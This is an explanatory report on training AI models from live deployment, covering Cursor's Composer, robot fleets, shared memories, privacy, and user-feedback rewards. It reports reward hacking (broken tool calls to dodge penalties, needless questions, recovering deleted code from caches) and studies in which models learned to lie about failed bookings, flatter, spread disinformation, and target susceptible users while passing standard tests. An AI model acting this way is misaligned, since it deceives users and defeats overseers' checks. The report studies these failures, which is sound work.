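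A model may also behave differently because it can tell that an environment is fake. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says this sometimes happens, and that the model then tries tricks to get a better reward. This practice may teach the model little about how to serve a customer, a problem that real sessions avoid.

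Cassano nevertheless calls live training "pretty inefficient". Each update needs so much fresh data that the training chips sit idle for long periods while users produce it. In simulated training, Cursor generates data and trains on it at the same time, accepting that some of the data is slightly stale. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provided infrastructure for the training, says each simulated update took 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the simulator produces 20 to 60 updates in the time live training takes to produce one. In simulation, the model can also attempt the same request 16 or even 128 times, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time.

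Live training also can't start with a weak model, because people would stop using it and leave no feedback. Cassano's team therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation before customers see it. Dzhulgakov describes live training as a finishing addition to this earlier work, and Cassano hopes it will one day be a very large one.

Most of the improvement so far seems to come from training before deployment. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, against 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model from Moonshot AI that Composer 2 started from. The technical report attributes this to further pretraining on code followed by RL in simulators, without live training. A CursorBench score can't be compared directly with changes in users' behaviour, but a 25-point gain over the base model is a much bigger change than the 3% drop in complaints from live training.

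### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor designed Tab's reward so that the model can avoid a penalty by making no suggestion. Composer learned two similar ways to avoid penalties, which Cursor hadn't intended.

One used broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, presumably because such examples looked like faulty data. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Discarding these examples neither directly encouraged nor discouraged broken calls, but every failure that followed valid calls made those calls less likely, so broken calls could take up a growing share of the attempts. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed it. Feng's team had the same problem with attempts that ran out of time.

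In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making an edit that looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't penalize all questions, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous.

In Tab's reward, the incentive to stay silent disappears once a suggestion has a better than 25% chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to ask questions instead of editing never reversed. Without a correction, the agent would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward to stabilize the rate. It hasn't published the new formula.

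This hack also makes the A/B results harder to interpret. If an agent makes only edits that are likely to be correct, a larger share of them will stay in the code. The 2.28% improvement would be more convincing if Cursor had also published how many edits each version made.

### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit a flaw at any point between data collection and reward calculation. But they argue that it's also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

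The two hacks only weakly support this argument. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring edit rates, and it doesn't mention complaints about either hack. Users who ran into broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the reward.

Cursor also catches cheating in simulators. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes practice tasks made by removing a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. The original tests serve as a verifiable reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds using agent-based monitoring tools, without help from customers.

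These particular tricks would be harder in live work. They succeeded because the answer had once existed and had left traces. When a customer asks for a new feature, the project usually doesn't contain a finished copy of it. Live training therefore removes some opportunities for cheating, but more because the tasks are different than because users are vigilant.

Users' responses can reveal faults that users notice and care about. Someone who has to answer three pointless questions before every edit will probably complain. The same person may miss a function that passes its tests but fails in rare cases, particularly if they accepted it without reading it. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't capture that.

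GitHub's experience suggests a more modest version of the claim, that users are a useful check on reward hacking when a company has evidence from them that it isn't using as the reward, such as complaints, interviews or how long the code survives. The accept rate could favour short, simple suggestions because real users accepted them, but GitHub says developers told it that these weren't what they needed. If a company adds one of these other kinds of evidence to the reward, it becomes less useful as a check.

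### How much live training has added

All the results for Tab and Composer come from Cursor, which sells them. Cursor has been open about its reward hacks, which is some reason to trust it, but it has also left out important information. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor announced Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged the connection after users discovered it. A co-founder called the omission "a miss".

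Outside tests of Composer 2.5 can't show how much live training helped, because they measured only the finished model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model did well against more expensive rivals in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. To isolate the effect of live training, Cursor would have to release results for two copies of a model that differed only in whether they received it.

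Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to harder environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had, and a new way of giving feedback. Cursor doesn't mention live training in its announcement. The new feedback is a form of on-policy self-distillation applied to one turn of a long attempt. For instance, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final score. Cursor gives the teacher a reminder of the available tools just before the error and trains the student to match the teacher on that turn only.

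A similar method might suit live sessions, since a user's correction often shows roughly where the agent went wrong. Cursor hasn't said that it uses the method on live sessions.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. These would be closer to the AI Patel wants, which learns one workplace, but they would learn more slowly because each update needs a large batch. If an update takes 5 billion tokens and an average task uses 1.4 million, as in the benchmark figures for Composer 2.5, one update would require about 3,600 tasks. A firm that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a day would need nearly four days to supply them, whereas Cursor's customers together supply billions of tokens every few hours. Four days could still be fast enough to learn a company's coding conventions, but a small team might wait months.

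Long tasks are a bigger gap in the evidence, since most of Composer's interactions with users are still fairly short. Cassano says the team is shortening the live cycle while it finds the right settings, but will have to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer work. If tasks took eight hours, a fully on-policy cycle would take at least that long, allowing at most three updates a day. Cursor has not published anything showing that live training improves an agent on tasks of that length.

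### Other companies and larger models

Other makers of coding tools also train on their customers' work, though usually with a longer gap between use and training. Windsurf, another AI code editor, trained its SWE-1 models on interactions from its own product (InfoQ, 2025) and compared them with other models in blind tests on live users. One measure was the agent's share of the changes in files it had edited. In *SWE-1*, Windsurf says it had "overfit" the model to its users' interactions and so wasn't surprised by the good results. That is a sensible way to build a product, but the results may be weak evidence of how well the model would work elsewhere.

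Cognition, whose products now include Windsurf, relied on RL in task environments to train SWE-1.5. It says its employees' everyday use of the model also guided decisions about tuning. Because people interpreted this experience and decided what to change, the process is slower than Cursor's cycle but less exposed to a flawed reward. Cognition also worked with Applied Compute on a separate model that finds bugs. Applied Compute says everything in the training run came from either the production environment or user feedback, but it doesn't describe updating the model continuously after release.

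Cursor's data have since gone into much larger models. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI plans to launch new model with Cursor as soon as Wednesday*. In July, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers work with agents and how agents use their tools.

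This is learning from deployment on a huge scale, but unlike in Composer's live cycle, the developers collected the records first and then trained a new model on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count this as continual learning. The developers then trained the model with RL on difficult problems in artificial environments. Engineers specified each problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If agents can save that much engineering work, companies have less reason to replace simulators with live training.

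Using product data also made Grok 4.5 harder to evaluate. An old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally ended up in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed the mistake, said its exact effect was unclear, and removed the data from training for future models.

For longer tasks, the two companies have continued to train models on problems built for that purpose. Cursor says Grok 4.7 had a longer RL run than Grok 4.6, with more weight on problems that take many hours. The companies may also be training on live sessions without saying so, but they publicly attribute better performance on long tasks to more training before release.

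Cursor's long-running agents learn during a job by keeping notes. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a test in which groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The models' weights stayed frozen, so Cursor tried having the agents record surprising discoveries in a shared "field guide" with a fixed line limit. Each new agent started with a copy.

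## Combining what many copies learn

The agents in Cursor's SQLite test shared a field guide, so one agent's discovery could help the rest. Patel imagines billions of AI workers that copy and merge everything they learn. A person learns from one career and from colleagues and books, but a model that learned from all its copies could gain more experience in a day than anyone gets in a lifetime.

### Rare cases

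The advantage is clearest for cases that hardly ever come up. Suppose a certain accounting problem arises in one job out of 10,000. Someone who does n jobs meets it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is 1/10,000. An accountant who does 200 jobs a year has about a 2% chance of meeting it in any given year, and a 55% chance over a forty-year career. If 100,000 copies of a model do one job each, about ten of them will meet it, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000.

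Ten encounters may not teach the model anything. If only one session in ten shows clearly how it turned out, the developer gets a single scored example. The ten sessions are also only 0.01% of the data, so an update that weights all sessions equally will hardly reflect them. The developer needs a way to identify them as related and train on them more heavily. Accountants also don't have to rely only on their own experience, because a colleague who has met the problem can explain it in a few minutes.

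### How quickly the returns diminish

Patel expects each additional thousand AI consultants to learn less than the last, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects that improvement will follow a power law in the number of copies, with each doubling removing the same fraction of the remaining failures.

Consulting may be an unusually easy case, though. Fields such as AI research or physical work may have much longer tails of rare problems, in which even the billionth copy could meet something new that matters. To see how much the length of the tail matters, suppose rare cases make up 10% of the work in two professions. One has 1,000 kinds of rare case, each arising in one job in 10,000, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each arising in one job in a million. The table shows the share of new jobs that would involve a kind of case no copy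 had met before.

| Jobs that all copies have done so far | 1,000 kinds of rare case | 100,000 kinds of rare case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 9.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically none | 3.7% |

After 100,000 jobs, further copies find almost nothing new in the profession with the shorter tail, but they still have most of the other profession's cases to discover. A model that generalized well would need fewer examples in both, because learning one kind of case would prepare it for similar ones. But an agent that handles 99% of a job may still need a person standing by for the rest, so learning the last few cases can be worth a lot.

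### Ways to merge lessons

How much copies gain from one another also depends on how the developer combines their lessons. Suppose 70% of a coding agent's customers want a colleague to review every change, and 30% want the agent to commit changes directly.

A developer can train one central model on everyone's trajectories, as Cursor does with Composer. Lessons that agree reinforce each other. Suppose, though, that 70% of customers want the model to ask for a review and 30% want it to commit directly. If the context shows which rule a customer follows, the model can learn both. Otherwise, RL pushes it towards always asking for a review, which is wrong for the other 30%.

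Federated learning keeps the trajectories where they are. Each site trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changed weights, which a coordinator averages:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from site k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total. If every site takes one gradient step from the same starting weights, the average equals one step on the pooled data, so conflicts have the same result as in a central model. If the sites take many steps before averaging, their weights diverge. Two copies may learn the same skill through different changes to the weights, and the average of those changes may not work as well as either. Each site also needs the model's weights and enough hardware to train them, and a laboratory that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to give them to customers.

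Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel cites, suggested a way to combine specialists without averaging their weights. Agents would learn separately on their jobs, and a shared "hive mind" model would then learn to imitate them through distillation, in batches. The shared model would still have to select which specialist to imitate in a given situation.

A shared memory combines lessons as text. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that gathers sessions from many users and groups them by the skill file each session used, which shows what repeatedly works or fails. The system then updates the skill files and sends them to every agent. Such a memory can hold contradictory notes, but an agent may then retrieve the wrong one.

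Finally, the developer can give each customer a separate adapter, a set of extra weights added to a common model. This keeps one customer's rule from overwriting another's, but a lesson learned for one customer doesn't reach the others, and each adapter learns from only one customer's data.

A system can combine these designs. Karanam would train lessons that apply to everyone into the shared model, such as how to use a tool that keeps failing. He would use the context for one user's preference never to use subagents, or for a fact such as a company's delisting from the stock exchange. He expects some learning to happen separately for each organization, or even for each of its customers. Someone has to decide where each lesson belongs, and Karanam thinks developers currently do this with very little information.

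### Robots that share a model

The best evidence on pooling physical experience comes from robots. In π*0.6 (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes RECAP, a method for learning from deployed robots. RECAP estimates whether each action went better than expected and trains the model on actions labelled accordingly. The robot can then prompt its model for the better kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate. The trained models could fold laundry in real homes and make espresso on a professional machine. But the company specialized the model for each task, so these results provide little evidence about combining lessons from different jobs.

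Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single model on eight jobs at once, using 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. Four robots restocked shop shelves, fridges and freezers. The other twelve, in groups of three, brewed Gongfu tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. Each of these longer tasks had five to eight steps and took three to five minutes. All the robots sent data from their attempts to a central trainer, which sent back a new version of the model every 50 training steps.

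A robot earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. As AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account of the work, points out, a late failure in making tea may come from a poor grasp near the beginning. The trainer therefore uses a critic to estimate how well each short run of H movements will turn out. Its target for that estimate is:

y = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

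Here r is any reward earned during the run, γ discounts later rewards, and s′ is the situation at the end of the run. V(s′) is the distribution of the critic's estimates for actions that robots have taken in situations like s′. The τ-quantile is one value from that distribution, and a higher τ gives a more optimistic value. If five such actions have estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, then τ = 0.52 gives 0.6. The system lowers τ when the estimates are widely spread, to avoid overconfidence.

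A success at the end of a task raises the estimate for the movements just before it, which raises the estimates for earlier movements. This lets the trainer combine one robot's good start with another's good finish, even if neither completed the whole task. This information spreads slowly through thousands of movements, so for the long tasks the team looked ten runs ahead at a time when training on older data. During live work they looked only one run ahead, possibly because human interventions made longer sequences misleading. The trainer then adjusted the model towards actions the critic rated more highly.

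On the four long tasks, the model averaged 0.68 after learning from human demonstrations and 0.79 after RL on previously collected data. Four hours of live work, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the average to 0.91. When a single estimate replaced the distribution, the final score was 0.78. Across all eight tasks, the model averaged 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the team's version of RECAP.

On the long tasks, each step earned partial or full credit, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the robots finished 95% of their tasks. If every step had an independent 91% chance of success, a robot would complete an eight-step task only 47% of the time. People also took over during training when robots needed help, so some of the improvement came from human corrections. Wang and colleagues compared training methods, not fleet sizes, and their results don't show whether making tea helped the robots restock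 shelves.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares fleet sizes. The robots had to pack a phone, a manual, a cable, a charger and a case into a box, which took two to three minutes. The initial model, trained on human demonstrations and corrections, succeeded 79.2% of the time. After this initial training, operators only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

When an attempt failed, the system took about three seconds of activity from shortly before the end and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot. It then trained more heavily on what those robots had done, which is one way to give rare problems more weight. With 16 robots, removing the search lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

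The researchers tested each resulting model on two robots that had not supplied training data:

| Robots in the training fleet | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 32 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

With four or eight robots, learning from experience made the model worse, probably because small fleets didn't collect enough successes to cover the ways the robots failed. Up to 64 robots, each doubling of the fleet removed between a third and just over half of the failures, which looks roughly like the power law Patel suggests. The last improvement is less certain because it is based on two failures in 120 trials instead of six.

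Every robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also collected more data. A few robots working for longer might have done as well. All the robots did the same task, which makes their lessons much easier to combine than those of an accountant and a programmer.

Pooling also requires a system that can handle copies finishing their work at different times. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, but a replay of their records suggests they would have made only a third as many if each update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt. The delays would be far worse for agents if some jobs took minutes and others took days.

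An earlier stage of the same project suggests a risk in learning from only one source. On a stool-assembly task, training with human corrections on a single robot cut success on the test robots from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. An adapter trained for one customer could overfit similarly, although it would only need to work for that customer.

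### Notes shared between users

In tests, language agents gained less from shared experience when they already had more relevant experience of their own. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a shared memory called ShareMem and tested it on recorded web pages with 20 simulated users. When a user's own agent had no experience of the website, shared notes raised the proportion of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points. When the agent already had relevant experience for about half of its tasks, the gain was 1.3 points. When it had relevant experience for nearly all of them, the gain disappeared.

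ShareMem deals with conflicts by sharing procedures but not preferences. A shared note might list the steps for a certain kind of code change, including a step to check the user's naming convention, which the agent looks up in that user's private memory. On a test of personal services such as food delivery and travel, this approach raised average success by about 1.8 points compared with using only each user's own experience.

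Average success was lower for all four models tested when agents could also access other users' preferences. Some agents applied another person's preferences despite source labels in the notes and instructions not to do so. This seems hard to prevent with labels alone, so storing each user's preferences separately is safer.

More shared notes didn't necessarily help either. On one set of coding conversations, a pool that the system had edited down to a single note led to a score of 71.7 out of 100, while a pool of 493 unedited notes led to 68.6. The two versions also wrote their notes differently, so pool size may not explain the whole difference. Bad examples did more damage when agents shared them. When Hu and colleagues replaced correct demonstrations with agents' own attempts, performance fell by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it.

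### Who owns the experience

Useful experience often belongs to someone who doesn't want to share it. Even a law firm's consent to share its work may not be enough, because the documents also contain its clients' secrets.

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' chats unless users opted out, but their standard business terms excluded customers' data from training by default. This exclusion is a problem for the proposal to learn from deployment, because much of the long, specialized work that agents could learn from happens inside businesses. Such terms can change quickly, however, as Anthropic had only begun training on ordinary consumer chats that autumn.

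Even with names removed from the data, a customer's information could reach a stranger through the shared weights, because language models sometimes memorize training text and repeat it. Federated learning reduces this risk less than it seems to, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that sites send. A shared note can also reveal a secret if it describes a procedure that only one company uses. ShareMem instructs a model to replace specific details with general descriptions, but the model may miss some.

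Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about any one customer. Training adds random noise so that, for any possible set of resulting models S,

P(S with the customer's data) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it)

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, one customer's data can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. Data from ten customers together can raise it by a factor of up to 2.7. Lessons that many customers share can therefore come through, while a lesson from a single customer mostly disappears in the noise. This works against the main benefit of pooling, since a rare case may have come up at only one company.

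Karanam, who worked on similar problems at Apple, proposes training on synthetic data. The developer would measure patterns in customers' data, generate new examples with similar patterns, check that the two sets resemble each other, and train on the new examples instead of the originals. He gives no results. Synthetic data seems well suited to teaching common patterns, but a rare case may be missing from it or resemble the original too closely to be private.

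Pooling within one organization avoids much of this conflict. Patel expects that a new AI worker could absorb the skills of a company's other AI workers within minutes. If a firm had 1,000 agents that each did 200 jobs a year, they would encounter the one-in-10,000 accounting problem about 20 times a year, without using anyone else's data. A firm with five such agents would encounter it about once in ten years, so small firms have the most to gain from sharing with outsiders.

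### Whether the biggest company wins

Patel doubts that continual learning will give one company a lead its competitors can't close, even though the company with the most users might learn from more copies, improve fastest and attract still more users. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually, so rivals will see how an early version works and copy it. He also points out that earlier feedback loops, such as user engagement with chatbots, haven't stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another. He suggests that staff moves, rumours and reverse engineering have helped competitors catch up.

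These examples may not be a good guide, because a rival can copy a training method much more easily than a year of private work. The value of that private experience again depends on how many kinds of rare case the profession has. Suppose the leader's agents have done a million jobs and a competitor's have done 100,000. In the profession with 1,000 kinds of rare case, both companies have seen nearly every kind. In the profession with 100,000 kinds, new cases make up 3.7% of the leader's jobs and 9.0% of the competitor's.

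If failures follow a power law, the exponent also matters. In the phone-packing experiment, failures were roughly inversely proportional to fleet size, an exponent of about 1, so ten times as much experience would remove about 90% of them. With an exponent of 0.1, the same increase would remove only about 21%, which a competitor might match with a better model. Nobody has measured the exponent for office work.

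The number of users is also a poor measure of usable experience. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could learn less about tax law than one with a hundred accounting firms that have agreed to share their work. In each profession, pooling may therefore favour whichever company gets permission to learn from the best experience, and that could be a different company each time.

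## What models learn when users supply the reward

A company with permission to learn from its customers' work must also consider which habits its model will pick up. Training reinforces whatever earned a good score, and people sometimes give good scores to flattery, false claims of success, or advice they will regret. Experiments with simulated users show that models can learn to exploit this tendency. Evidence from live systems is much more limited, and some of the most serious concerns are still predictions.

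### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated replies on a ten-point scale, according to *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the work. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The training method, KTO, suits deployment because it doesn't need two answers to the same request.

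The experiment drew on 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about urges such as violence or drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
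| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The model's replies, once the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these situations. It learned the harmful replies within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued.

In a second version of the therapy setting, most users gave sensible ratings and only 2% were easily led. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, whom it recognised from their background information, while giving everyone else proper advice. So few users are enough because the model can target them. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model treated everyone alike, the reply would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and the model would learn to avoid it. But if it can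 tell users apart, it can give the reply only to susceptible users and earn +1 each time. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The researchers tried two remedies, but neither reliably prevented harmful behaviour. Adding general safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talks, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to recognise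 as a fault. In therapy talks and politics, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But they designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment shows how training on such ratings affects models, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them. It also provides little evidence about long tasks, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce a larger effect.

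### What real users approve of

Real people sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. In some conversations, users asked for one romantic message after another and appeared to send them with little or no change. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

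Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the riskier answers higher. Their results suggest that a developer who relied on users' ratings alone would reinforce some of the wrong replies. The study only observed existing conversations, however, so it doesn't show that training on those ratings made Claude worse.

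When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on hearts from real users, they saw milder side effects than Williams and colleagues did. The most aggressively trained version said needless goodbyes and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence seems most likely to matter. Averages over all users, or even over one type of conversation, could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. There is little public evidence about live training of this kind, apart from cases such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers train a model on real users' approval and then test whether it manipulates the susceptible ones.

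A model might still learn to flatter users if developers removed user ratings from its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures flattery after each stage of training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. On one set of questions, the model's score for validating the user rose from 18.9 to 80.9 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The score fell to 75.6 after preference training, but the model became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of a question. A developer who trains only on approved transcripts could therefore still teach the model to flatter.

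Jackson and colleagues argue that real users catch cheating, and the booking task shows when this should hold. A real user will discover that there is no ticket when they try to travel, which a simulated user never does. If the trainer then replaces the original good rating with the complaint, as developers of advertising models do when a purchase ends in a refund, the model is no longer rewarded for lying. This works only if the complaint arrives and the developer links it to the right session. It wouldn't help with a user who was glad to hear that one more drink would do no harm and never blamed the chatbot for what followed.

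### When the job rewards the wrong thing

Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove any that reward cheating. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), Subramani and colleagues point out that a developer loses much of this control when a model learns on the job. They describe learning after release as another stage of training, where the goal is to do well at whatever job the model has. They compare this with human work, where people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulation. They also cite Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which a simulated student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, so an agent that learns to please this student learns to help hide its own involvement.

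El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win sales, votes or attention by writing product pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories. Both models are newer than the Llama model Williams and colleagues used. The model being trained wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the trainer reinforced the winner. In the variant reported below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

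| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

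Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rises are small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more attention. Dishonesty also didn't always explain a message's success. Qwen misrepresented products 40% more often after training, but won only about half a percentage point more of its contests against the original model. Some of the false claims may have been a by-product of a more promotional style.

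The audiences were simulated here too, but El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but a live seller would also face returns and bad reviews, which the simulation left out.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for engagement. The model plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from paid annotators' preferences. The researchers found users' reactions too noisy to be the main training signal, but they selected examples using whether people continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement.

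Version 12 was the exception. In the live test, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%, and the model had started to overuse emojis. Its replies had won 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model built on user traffic, but only 43.7% of those scored by one built on internal conversations. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. Real users exposed a fault that a reward model had missed, as Jackson and colleagues would expect. However, because the goal was engagement, a version that kept lonely people talking by making them more dependent on it might have passed the same test.

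A bad incentive in one job might also affect the model's behaviour in others. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to act harmfully or deceptively on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful habits from one type of conversation also often appeared in another. Even a harmless training goal can have bad side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warmer made more mistakes, and the effect on the odds of a wrong answer was about 25% larger when the user had stated a belief.

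Ordinary work contains far more good examples than these experiments did, so learning from it may not cause such broad changes. There is no public evidence from a live agent either way. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about continued character training, which aims to give a model stable values and manner. A developer could add a little of it before each release, perhaps daily. Williams and colleagues got poor results from adding safety data, which is a reason for doubt, but they used general examples of safe answers. Training aimed at the particular habits that a job encourages might work better.

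### Losing safety training to harmless work

Training can also weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody rewards bad behaviour. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk with slides from February 2026, Chan quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can degrade a model's safety training. Chan also describes an experiment in which training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a base model, which continues text instead of acting as an assistant.

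This is a form of catastrophic forgetting. A month of bug fixes contains few requests that a model should refuse, so an update that weakens its refusals hardly increases the training loss, and training on this data doesn't restore them.

User ratings can make this worse. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting users' heart reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals, since people rarely react warmly to being refused. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly. They therefore kept a separate safety reward with its own set of dangerous prompts, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions they trained on hearts.

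A separate reward at least gives the trainer a reason to preserve refusals, and so does replaying old safety examples. The developer owns these examples, so replaying them doesn't require keeping customers' data. But there is little public evidence on whether replaying them works over many updates. Nie and colleagues report that unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across their versions. That is good for users, but a falling refusal rate could also mean that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests, so developers need to measure both unnecessary refusals and refusals of dangerous requests.

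### Limits on drift

A more general remedy is to limit how far updates can move the model, whatever the data contain. Han and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

E[R] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p gives the new model's probabilities, p₀ gives those of a reference model, and KL is the gap between them, as in self-distillation. A larger β makes drift more expensive. For each request, the probabilities that maximise this total are proportional to

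p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

where y is a possible reply. Suppose the reference model gives a manipulative reply 1% of the time and an honest one 99% of the time, and users' ratings make the manipulative reply worth one point more. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to about 7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is over 99%.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. If the developer measures drift from the model it tested before release, the probability in the first case stays at 7% however long training continues. If it measures drift from the latest version instead, the factor applies again in every cycle, and the probability of the manipulative reply would reach 36% after two cycles, 80% after three and over 99% after five. On a five-hour schedule like Cursor's, five cycles take about a day. Real updates rarely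 reach this optimum, so the change would accumulate more slowly.

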